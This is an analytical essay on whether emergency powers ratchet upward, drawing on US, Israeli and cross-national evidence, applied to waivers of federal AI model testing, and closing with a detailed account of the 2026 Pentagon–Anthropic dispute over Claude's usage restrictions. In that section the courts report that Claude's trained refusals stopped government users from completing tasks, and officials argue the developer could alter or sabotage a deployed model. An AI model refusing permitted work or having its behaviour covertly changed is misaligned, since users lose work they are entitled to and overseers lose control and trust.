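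Other accounts give less principled reasons for the cancellation. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation", and describes the order as about as mild as a serious government response could be. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) notes that leading developers were already submitting models for voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed the order without a ceremony. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured a shorter review and an understanding that it would cover only advanced models.

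The order did not declare an emergency, so it is a ratchet only in the loose sense that alarm about hacking produced a review that might outlast the alarm. The two fears that Sacks reportedly expressed also need different safeguards. The clause that disclaims mandatory licensing does little to stop the review from becoming a license in practice, since a company that wants federal contracts may feel unable to refuse a voluntary review. The clause also cannot bind a later president, who could sign a new order without it. But a president would need a statute to make the review compulsory, and Ball and Frazier doubt that the existing statutes they examined would be enough, so Congress would probably have to act.

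What happened to Biden's order suggests this outcome is not inevitable, since neither federal testing nor its removal has been permanent so far.

### Which direction each mechanism favors

| Mechanism | A waived gate stays waived | A review becomes a license |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | Strong: the added risk appears in no budget | Weaker: developers notice delays and complain |
| Changed beliefs | Likely if no visible accident follows the waiver | Likely if reviewed models still come out on time |
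| Customers' dependence | Strong | Little effect |
| New agencies | Little effect, since a waiver needs no staff | Strong: reviewers, benchmarks and secure access remain |
| Precedent | Weak in court if the waiver was informal | Stronger if a court or Congress has approved the review |
| Rising doses | Each shortened review makes the next cut look small | Each new incident invites a longer or wider review |

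The change in beliefs that Higgs describes favors keeping emergency powers more than the table shows. Skipping a test usually causes no visible harm, even when it was a bad risk, while a slow review annoys someone every time. If each waived model has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident, a government could grant ten waivers and still have about a 60 percent chance of having no serious accidents. After ten waivers without an accident, officials would conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

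Competition with China probably favors waivers as well. In the same symposium, Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm extend Higgs's model to two countries and argue that each government's expansion becomes a crisis for the other, leaving both less opportunity to retreat. If a Chinese release justified an American waiver, and the resulting American model justified faster releases in China, neither government would have a calm period to restore its checks. The rivalry could also keep controls against the theft of model weights in place permanently, because they seem to help in the race.

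The agency mechanism is the main force on the other side, but it is weak as long as no single office runs the federal review. It would become much stronger if Congress gave the reviewers a budget and a director. Large developers might also come to favor a licensing requirement once they had paid for the staff to obtain a license, since smaller rivals would find it harder to do the same.

Both outcomes could happen together if the government kept a permanent review but regularly exempted models it wanted quickly. A developer's treatment would then depend on how useful its model was to officials at the time, and the executive would have gained authority both to hold models back and to let them through.

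## Evidence on how emergency powers grow and persist

People arguing about the ratchet often conflate three outcomes. A declaration of emergency may stay in force after officials stop using it. A power may stay in use, with or without a declaration. An emergency that ended promptly may have done lasting harm. In the American record, these outcomes often occur separately.

| Emergency | Declaration | Powers | Lasting harm |
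|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Ended in 1952 | Most controls ended by 1947 | Interned families lost homes and businesses |
| Iran hostage crisis, 1979 | Still in force | Sanctions still in use | Disputed |
| Protection of Iraqi assets, 2003 | Still in force | Original provisions ended in 2014 | None obvious |
| Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Ended within two months | Ended | Probably small |
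| COVID-19, 2020 | Ended in April 2023 | Some emergency drug authorizations continued | Disputed |

A researcher who counted only declarations would rank the emergency over Iraqi assets above the Second World War, with its mass internment.

### Emergencies that ended

Many emergencies did not last, though people who believe in the ratchet tend to cite those that did. In February 1917 Woodrow Wilson declared the first formal national emergency, over a shortage of merchant ships, and the government ended it in 1921 along with other wartime measures. Little (2025) notes in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* that Franklin Roosevelt's proclamations of 1939 and 1941 also ended after the war they concerned. Truman canceled them in April 1952, almost seven years after the fighting stopped and during the steel dispute.

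The United States ended most of its Second World War controls soon after the war. Gasoline rationing stopped within a day of Japan's surrender, most price controls were gone by the end of 1946, and sugar rationing ended in 1947. Federal spending fell from more than 40 percent of national output in 1944 to about 11 percent in 1948, only a little above its level in 1940. Measured by spending, the retreat was nearly complete, but Higgs would answer that spending doesn't measure what people came to accept during the war. Some wartime measures also remain, including the withholding of income tax from wages, which Congress first required on a large scale in 1943, and a form of rent control that still covers some apartments in New York.

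Truman declared a national emergency over Korea in December 1950, and later presidents used it to exercise powers for the Vietnam War without going back to Congress. In 1973 a Senate committee found it still in force, along with Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon had declared. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In 1977 it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which was meant to limit the economic powers that presidents had been exercising under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Existing uses of the 1917 act continued, and presidents kept renewing the embargo on Cuba under it.

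Congress can therefore take emergency authority back, but the vote came after the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, and after Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia had damaged trust in the presidency.

Lists of emergencies do not show a slower change in how presidents get emergency powers. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, explain that presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often acted without authority in a crisis and risked impeachment or personal lawsuits. Congress then decided whether to ratify the act or cover the president's liability. This practice was close to Gross's extra-legal model. In the twentieth century, Congress began to delegate powers beforehand. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, it passed 22 statutes that let the president take control of private property for the war. The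 country had moved toward accommodation, and presidents no longer had to take the personal risk that Gross's model relies on.

### Ninety-one declarations since 1979

Under the 1976 act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The declaration grants no powers of its own but lets the president use powers in other statutes, at least 150 of them according to Little. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court found such votes unconstitutional, so Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

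Trump's 2019 emergency at the Mexican border tested the new rule. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolutions. It ended only after he lost the 2020 election, when Biden revoked it on his first day in office, much as Posner and Vermeule would expect. Trump declared it again on 20 January 2025, after winning back the presidency.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and 24 June 2026. The number in force at one time rose from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) to 40 in April 2022 (Casey and Wilhelm 2022) and 48 in early 2026 (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

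That growth clearly comes in part from presidents declaring more emergencies, though it could also reflect their refusal to end them. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Spokesman-Review (2025). The Brennan Center lists 11 in the first 17 months of Trump's second term.

Grouping the declarations by date avoids looking only at those that lasted. Going by the Brennan Center's notes on each one, only six of the 29 emergencies declared before 2001 were still in force in June 2026, compared with 21 of the 30 declared from 2001 to 2018. The later group has had less time to end, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the early emergencies were also formally ended but continued under another declaration. In 1994, for example, President Clinton revoked a 1990 emergency over chemical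 and biological weapons by folding it into a broader one on weapons of mass destruction, which is still in force. But presidents did end emergencies over Nicaragua, South Africa and Liberia when relations with those countries changed.

Casey and colleagues estimate that an IEEPA emergency typically lasts nearly a decade. By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 such emergencies, 46 of which were ongoing.

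The oldest emergency still in force is Carter's, over the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency because the sanctions depend on it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that the hostage crisis "is not currently an emergency". The emergency power is still in regular use. FAS (2019), the website of the Federation of American Scientists, describes an Australian exporter whom an American court had just sentenced under it.

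This is weaker evidence of a power grab than it looks. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency, and it had repeatedly told presidents to use the act for sanctions. Legislators who wanted the sanctions apparently found it convenient to let the president declare and renew the emergencies. In doing so, they gave up a say in when the sanctions stop.

This September, Trump renewed the national emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The emergency lets a president call up reservists and keep soldiers past the end of their tours. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* argues that executive power "has only expanded" since those attacks. "Only" is too strong, because Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

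Presidents also use existing emergencies for new purposes. In 2015, Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity to freeze hackers' property. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on that declaration to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

In the test case, the president would not need to declare a new emergency. The 2015 cyber emergency is in force, and on 26 August 2026 Trump declared another to secure the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new emergency concerns grid equipment made abroad, according to Little. Trump had declared a similar emergency in 2020, which Biden suspended for 90 days and which nobody appears to have renewed. But a declaration only lets a president use powers that other statutes provide, and neither the 2015 nor the 2026 emergency gives a president an obvious power to lift a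 state's AI testing duty.

### Export controls without an export control act

A president can use emergency powers to keep rules in force after the law authorizing them expires. The Export Administration Act of 1979 needed periodic renewal, and Congress let it lapse several times. Each time, the president declared an emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to keep the export controls in force. The first of these emergencies began in October 1983 and lasted two months. Others ran from March 1984 to July 1985, from 1990 to 1993 and from 1994 to April 2001.

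On 17 August 2001, President George W. Bush declared the last emergency used to keep export controls in force before the permanent statute of 2018. The emergency outlived that main purpose, and Trump renewed it again in August 2025. Casey and Wilhelm explain that presidents still use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for certain controls related to weapons of mass destruction.

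The power survived past its expiry date even though legislators failed to renew it. The same could happen with a two-week AI waiver if another statute let the president achieve the same result after the waiver expired.

### The widening Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act grants fewer powers than it did in 1950, but the government can use them for many more purposes. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense to include energy, disaster preparation and, since 2003, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A president could therefore use the act after an attack on the power grid without stretching the definition.

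Presidents have followed Congress into these areas. In January 2001 Clinton used the act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that they feared could not pay, and Bush briefly continued the order. Later presidents used the act for masks and ventilators, infant formula and heat pumps. On 20 April 2026 Trump made five determinations under it, all tied to the energy emergency he had declared on returning to office. Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries.

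Most of this growth is in spending. The April determinations rest on section 303, which lets the government buy goods and support their production. A company that receives a subsidy for transformers is in a very different position from one that must hand over an AI model. Higgs drew the same distinction between the size of government and its power to command. The California gas order is the better precedent for variant C of the test case, in which the developer objects, because it compelled unwilling sellers, though the gas was a product they already sold.

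### Israel's emergency since 1948

Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, within days of independence, and has never ended it. Since the 1990s the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has had to renew it at least once a year and has always done so.

Several Israeli statutes apply only during a state of emergency. A 1979 law lets the defense minister detain people without trial, and a 1957 law regulating goods and services has been used by ministries for ordinary economic business. Renewing the emergency for another year is always easier than replacing these laws so that it can end. In 2012 the High Court dismissed a petition against the emergency that civil rights lawyers had filed 13 years earlier, partly because the government had started to replace the laws that depended on it.

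Israel has faced repeated wars, so its emergency can't be called a pretext in the way the one declared over the Iran hostages might be. But its case suggests that a yearly legislative vote may not be enough to end emergency rule. A governing coalition already has the simple majority it needs to renew the emergency, and every law that comes to depend on the emergency adds a reason to do so. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal would at least have given the opposition a veto.

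The United States and Israel declared their emergencies, but governments can also use emergency powers without a declaration. A count of declared emergencies would miss the series of presidential orders in India that, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree".

### Do emergencies damage democracies?

The most direct test of lasting harm is in *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020). It compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode, meaning to lose some democratic attributes, under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four in every 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, seven in 100 would erode under an emergency.

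An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 percent for 60 democracies over the same years. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

The bigger difficulty is establishing causation. The earlier draft compares an emergency to a fever because it may be both a symptom of a democracy's decline and something that speeds it. A country with riots and a collapsing currency is more likely to declare an emergency, and more likely to lose its democracy whether or not it declares one. A better test would compare countries that declared an emergency with countries that suffered similar shocks and didn't, though there may be too few such cases.

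*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, the formal declaration that Lührmann and Rooney measured may only accompany other changes that weaken democracy.

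When Trump declared the border emergency in 2019, Lührmann and Rooney applied their results to the United States in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. They thought that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's had been, but that the declaration still carried real risks. That seems a fair reading of their results, which are an average across 60 very different countries.

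### When governments declare, and when they break their own rules

In *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions. The provisions differ in how much power they grant, to whom, and how easily a government can invoke them.

In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments that needed fewer approvals or had to meet fewer conditions to declare one did so more often after natural disasters, but not during political turmoil. This may be because a government that fears for its survival will go through almost any procedure to declare an emergency, but after a flood it considers whether the declaration is worth the trouble.

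Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* More terrorist incidents made an emergency more likely, but governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike them. This supports Posner and Vermeule's view that public opinion restrains executives. But repression rose substantially after a declaration, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. The last result could mean that emergencies fail to prevent attacks, or only that governments declare them where they expect more violence.

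In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found larger negative effects on rights where an emergency was easier to declare. Some of their results on natural disasters surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, constitutions are not assigned at random, and a government that already disregards rights may also have written a constitution that makes emergencies easy to declare.

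For another dataset, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did. Most declarations were therefore lawful, contrary to what a strong version of Schmitt's decisionism suggests. A Schmittian could reply that many constitutions let an executive do whatever it likes, so obeying them requires no restraint. A lawful declaration can also lead to unlawful acts later.

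Among the 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, violations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. One might expect the opposite, since a longer list gives a government more lawful options.

### What happened to the pandemic powers

Many governments faced COVID-19 at almost the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that about half of the governments with constitutional emergency provisions declared an emergency.

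Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that this time unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both raised the risk. Perhaps democratic constitutions had stricter limits, which governments exceeded during a long epidemic, or perhaps violations are easier to find where courts and journalists look for them. Either way, the result is a problem for the accommodation model, which holds that generous emergency clauses keep governments within the law.

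These studies explain which governments declared emergencies and which broke the rules better than they explain which powers lasted. Outcomes varied by country. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. The American emergency ended on 10 April 2023, when Biden signed a joint resolution of Congress. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but the government declared a new emergency in May 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

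Of the cases in this record, American drug regulation most closely resembles an AI release gate. In December 2020 the Food and Drug Administration let Pfizer and BioNTech distribute their vaccine on about two months of follow-up data, well before a normal approval. The companies continued the trial and won full approval in August 2021, eight months after the emergency authorization. However, the agency could still waive the ordinary approval standard for COVID-19 products by granting emergency authorizations after the public health emergency expired in May 2023.

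### War and the Supreme Court

Most lawyers believe that judges side with the government in wartime. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the evidence for this belief consisted almost entirely of famous cases, such as *Milligan* and *Korematsu*. They gathered every civil rights and liberties case the Supreme Court had decided over about six decades, and compared rulings made during wars and other international crises with those made in peacetime.

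The study found that the justices were substantially more likely to rule against rights claims during a crisis in cases unrelated to it. For example, a defendant who challenged the search of his car was less likely to win if the country was at war. The study found no effect in the cases most directly related to the war.

To explain this, Epstein and colleagues conjecture that because the stakes are high in war cases, the justices avoid weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. In ordinary cases, on this account, they still weigh the two as usual, and the war influences the result. *Youngstown* and the 2026 tariff ruling both fit this conjecture.

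Few cases directly concern war, so a real effect on them could easily go undetected. The justices also choose most of their cases, and may avoid a dispute they do not want to decide during a war. In counts of cases where the federal government is a party, presidents appear to win somewhat more often during major wars, so the question is still open.

The effect may not last. Levey (2013) studied the Court's terms from 1994 to 2004 and found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after the 2001 attacks, but only for two terms. That counts against a ratchet in judges' behavior. But the rulings from those terms remain precedents, so Epstein and colleagues advise judges to give wartime rulings less weight in ordinary cases.

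This research therefore gives little reason to expect a court in variant C to defer simply because of the blackout. The people less likely to win would be those with unrelated claims, such as a defendant who objects to a police search that an AI system prompted.

### What carries over to release gates

The most useful lesson is that a waiver of an AI test is more likely to end if it expires unless Congress extends it, and if no other statute grants the same power. Emergencies that a president can renew alone have often lasted for decades, while the British pandemic powers mostly ended when their time limit ran out. Israel's experience suggests that Congress should vote early, before other laws or services depend on the waiver.

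How easily officials can waive a review probably matters as well. In variant A, they can end the federal review with a telephone call. If AI gates behave like emergency constitutions, that ease will matter less during a major attack, when a president would also accept a more difficult procedure, than during the lesser problems that follow. Officials might cut a review short for a hurricane, a failed software update or a busy election week. This inference deserves only modest confidence because it rests on an analogy between constitutions and one unpublished review process.

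The figures on democratic decline apply poorly to AI oversight. Lührmann and Rooney measured what happens to whole political systems, and skipping a single test is not equivalent to declaring a state of emergency. Their 75 percent figure also does not measure how often a suspended rule is restored.

Waivers of a single rule are a closer comparison for AI testing, and two of them went well. After Hurricane Katrina, President Bush suspended a law that requires builders on federal projects to pay workers the local going rate. Unions and members of both parties objected, and he restored it within two months. Regulators allowed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine into use before full approval, and Pfizer finished its trial because it wanted full approval. In both cases, someone had a reason to bring the rule back and enough public information to act on. An AI developer whose model is already selling may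 have little reason to finish the tests, and the people the tests protect are scattered and may not know that officials waived the tests.

The Brennan Center could compile its list of emergencies because presidents must publish each declaration and renewal. Officials who shorten the federal review of an AI model don't have to publish that decision, so future researchers may have no comparable record of AI waivers to study.

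## The Pentagon's 2026 action against Anthropic's usage restrictions

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. Anthropic sued, which created a detailed public record of the dispute, and two courts reached opposite results on closely related orders. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin.

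### From "all lawful uses" to a supply chain risk

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and fires. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on military systems or see what the military asked Claude to do.

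In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new military platform, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

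Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, military contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the label would treat Anthropic as a danger, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier can be both, because an unreliable company is dangerous when the government depends on it.

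Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies started cutting off access that day.

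Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the justification afterwards, on 2 March, the next business day. In a four-page memo, he argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. On 3 March, Hegseth formally excluded the company under two statutes. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

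### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the statutes, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Before Judge Lin in California, the company challenged the designation under the other statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the posts |
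|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth post their orders | 0 |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes both formal designations | 4 |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both cases | 10 |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the posted orders and the § 3252 designation | 27 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation | 40 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | 181 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation, 2–1 | 210 |
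| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

Lin's injunction of 26 March barred the Pentagon from carrying out the posted orders or the § 3252 designation while the case continued, but left it free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

Thirteen days later, the three judges in Washington left the other designation in force. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported.

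In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also ruled that the § 3252 designation exceeded the statute. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government promptly told the appeals court that her ruling did not help Anthropic there, because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes. Three weeks later the majority in Washington upheld the other designation.

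### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the explanation is that Congress wrote the two statutes differently.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute beforehand | Required beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
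| Outcome for the Pentagon | Lost | Won |

Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she saw no reason to think a company that argues about a contract will secretly sabotage its product. She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards Congress required. He was supposed to explain to congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and Hegseth had relied on Michael's instead.

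Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read § 4713 much more broadly. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes their reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). According to that analysis, they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a supplier needs no hostile motive to fall under the statute, because the judges considered "what Anthropic does" rather than its reasons.

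The wording does not fully explain the split, because both lists begin with sabotage and malicious functions. A judge could read the broader words at the end of § 4713 in light of those examples, and Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, reached a conclusion close to Lin's. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history, and found that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

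Henderson's objection is strong because companies routinely limit how customers may use their software, and a definition that turns an openly stated limit into a security threat leaves the word "risk" with little meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority can answer that "any person" is broader than "adversary", and that a commander whose software fails to carry out an order faces the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

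The courts also described the facts differently. Michael had mainly worried that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. In California, Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers then argued that the company might "poison" a future version instead. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before they deploy it. Lin added that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic as the only concern specific to the company.

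The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and that these refusals had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. Lin had not treated this as a danger. The majority also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection.

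The majority's best point is about refusals, because dropping a contract term would not remove behavior trained into the model. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could probably exclude almost any of them.

The third difference was over how much deference to give the government. Katsas wrote that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security. At the hearing in May, he and Rao, both Trump appointees, had already doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic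 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin agreed that the government was owed deference, but she thought it could not make up for the lack of evidence of a threat.

Lin's skepticism came partly from how officials had behaved. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years and given Anthropic high security clearances. Michael was still negotiating with the company the day after Hegseth declared it an unacceptable risk. Trump and Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance" in their posts, which suggested that they wanted to punish it. In Washington, the majority, Katsas and Rao, concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. They were reviewing only the § 4713 designation, whereas Lin also had to rule on the posts, where the evidence of retaliation was clearest.

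The courts also disagreed about urgency. Under § 4713, the head of an agency may act first and hear the company afterwards if an urgent security interest requires it. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March but did not receive Hegseth's full written determination under that statute until 19 March, according to the company's brief (Anthropic (2026)). The majority thought this was prompt enough. Lin, who considered the other designation, found no urgency because the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months also made an immediate danger harder to believe.

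Anthropic argues in its October petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by mid-November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so. That forecast is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

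### What the Pentagon did while the courts worked

Lin issued the injunction 27 days after the posts. This was slightly slower than in 1952, when Judge Pine issued his 22 days after Truman seized the steel mills. Anthropic sued 10 days after the posts. A company with its papers ready could have sued sooner, but the 17 days from filing to injunction are still far longer than the one night in the test case.

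The government appealed the injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay, and by late August it had complied for five months. It gave up less by complying than it might seem, because the § 4713 designation was still in force and OpenAI had announced, within hours of the break with Anthropic, a deal to supply the Pentagon.

Delay also helped the Pentagon in the other case. In early March its chief information officer had told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline fell at the beginning of September, about three weeks before the appeals court decided whether the exclusion was lawful. The extent of the removal is unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's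 federal contracts had not been terminated.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. The company briefed several agencies on Mythos, the model it had held back from the public, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

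Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the courts affected only how much keeping them cost the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The injunction removed much of that pressure. Without it, Anthropic might have had to choose between its restrictions and a large part of its business.

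### How the theories did

Decisionism describes 27 February well. The president and Hegseth announced the decision, and their subordinates produced the legal grounds over the next few days. Lin inferred that officials had written the record to justify a decision already made. But a government that considered itself above the law in an emergency would not have obeyed a district judge for five months during what other judges called an active military conflict. This is only moderate evidence against Schmitt, because the government gave up so little by obeying.

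Posner and Vermeule expected that a president facing a company's refusal would bargain and make threats, as Hegseth did on 24 February. They would also point out that the Pentagon invoked two statutes on the same day and needed only one to hold. Their view that judges defer on security matters fits the rulings in Washington but not Lin's, and Lawfare had predicted early on that the designation would probably fail in court. Politics may also have helped Anthropic, but the clearest pressure on the government to soften its position came from its own interest in Mythos, not from voters or judges.

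The accommodation model best explains the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Congress had written an exception for urgent cases into § 4713, Hegseth used it, and the judges checked his action against the statute and approved it. They also read ordinary words broadly, a kind of accommodation that Gross warned is the hardest to see. Katsas and Rao did not limit their definition of "manipulate" to wartime, so unless the full court or Congress changes it, a later secretary could rely on it in peacetime. That would support the ratchet theory, but one ruling that the full court may still overturn is not enough to establish a ratchet.

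Lin's rulings are closer to business as usual. She applied the ordinary tests for retaliation and due process and asked the government to prove that it could not have waited. Supporters of the Pentagon think her approach overlooks what is special about military suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with her that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a vital AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

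Nobody followed Gross's extra-legal model by admitting that they had broken the law and asking the public to approve. Government lawyers came closest to an admission when they conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. They then asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order it. Dyzenhaus's compulsion of legality explains this better than Gross's model does.

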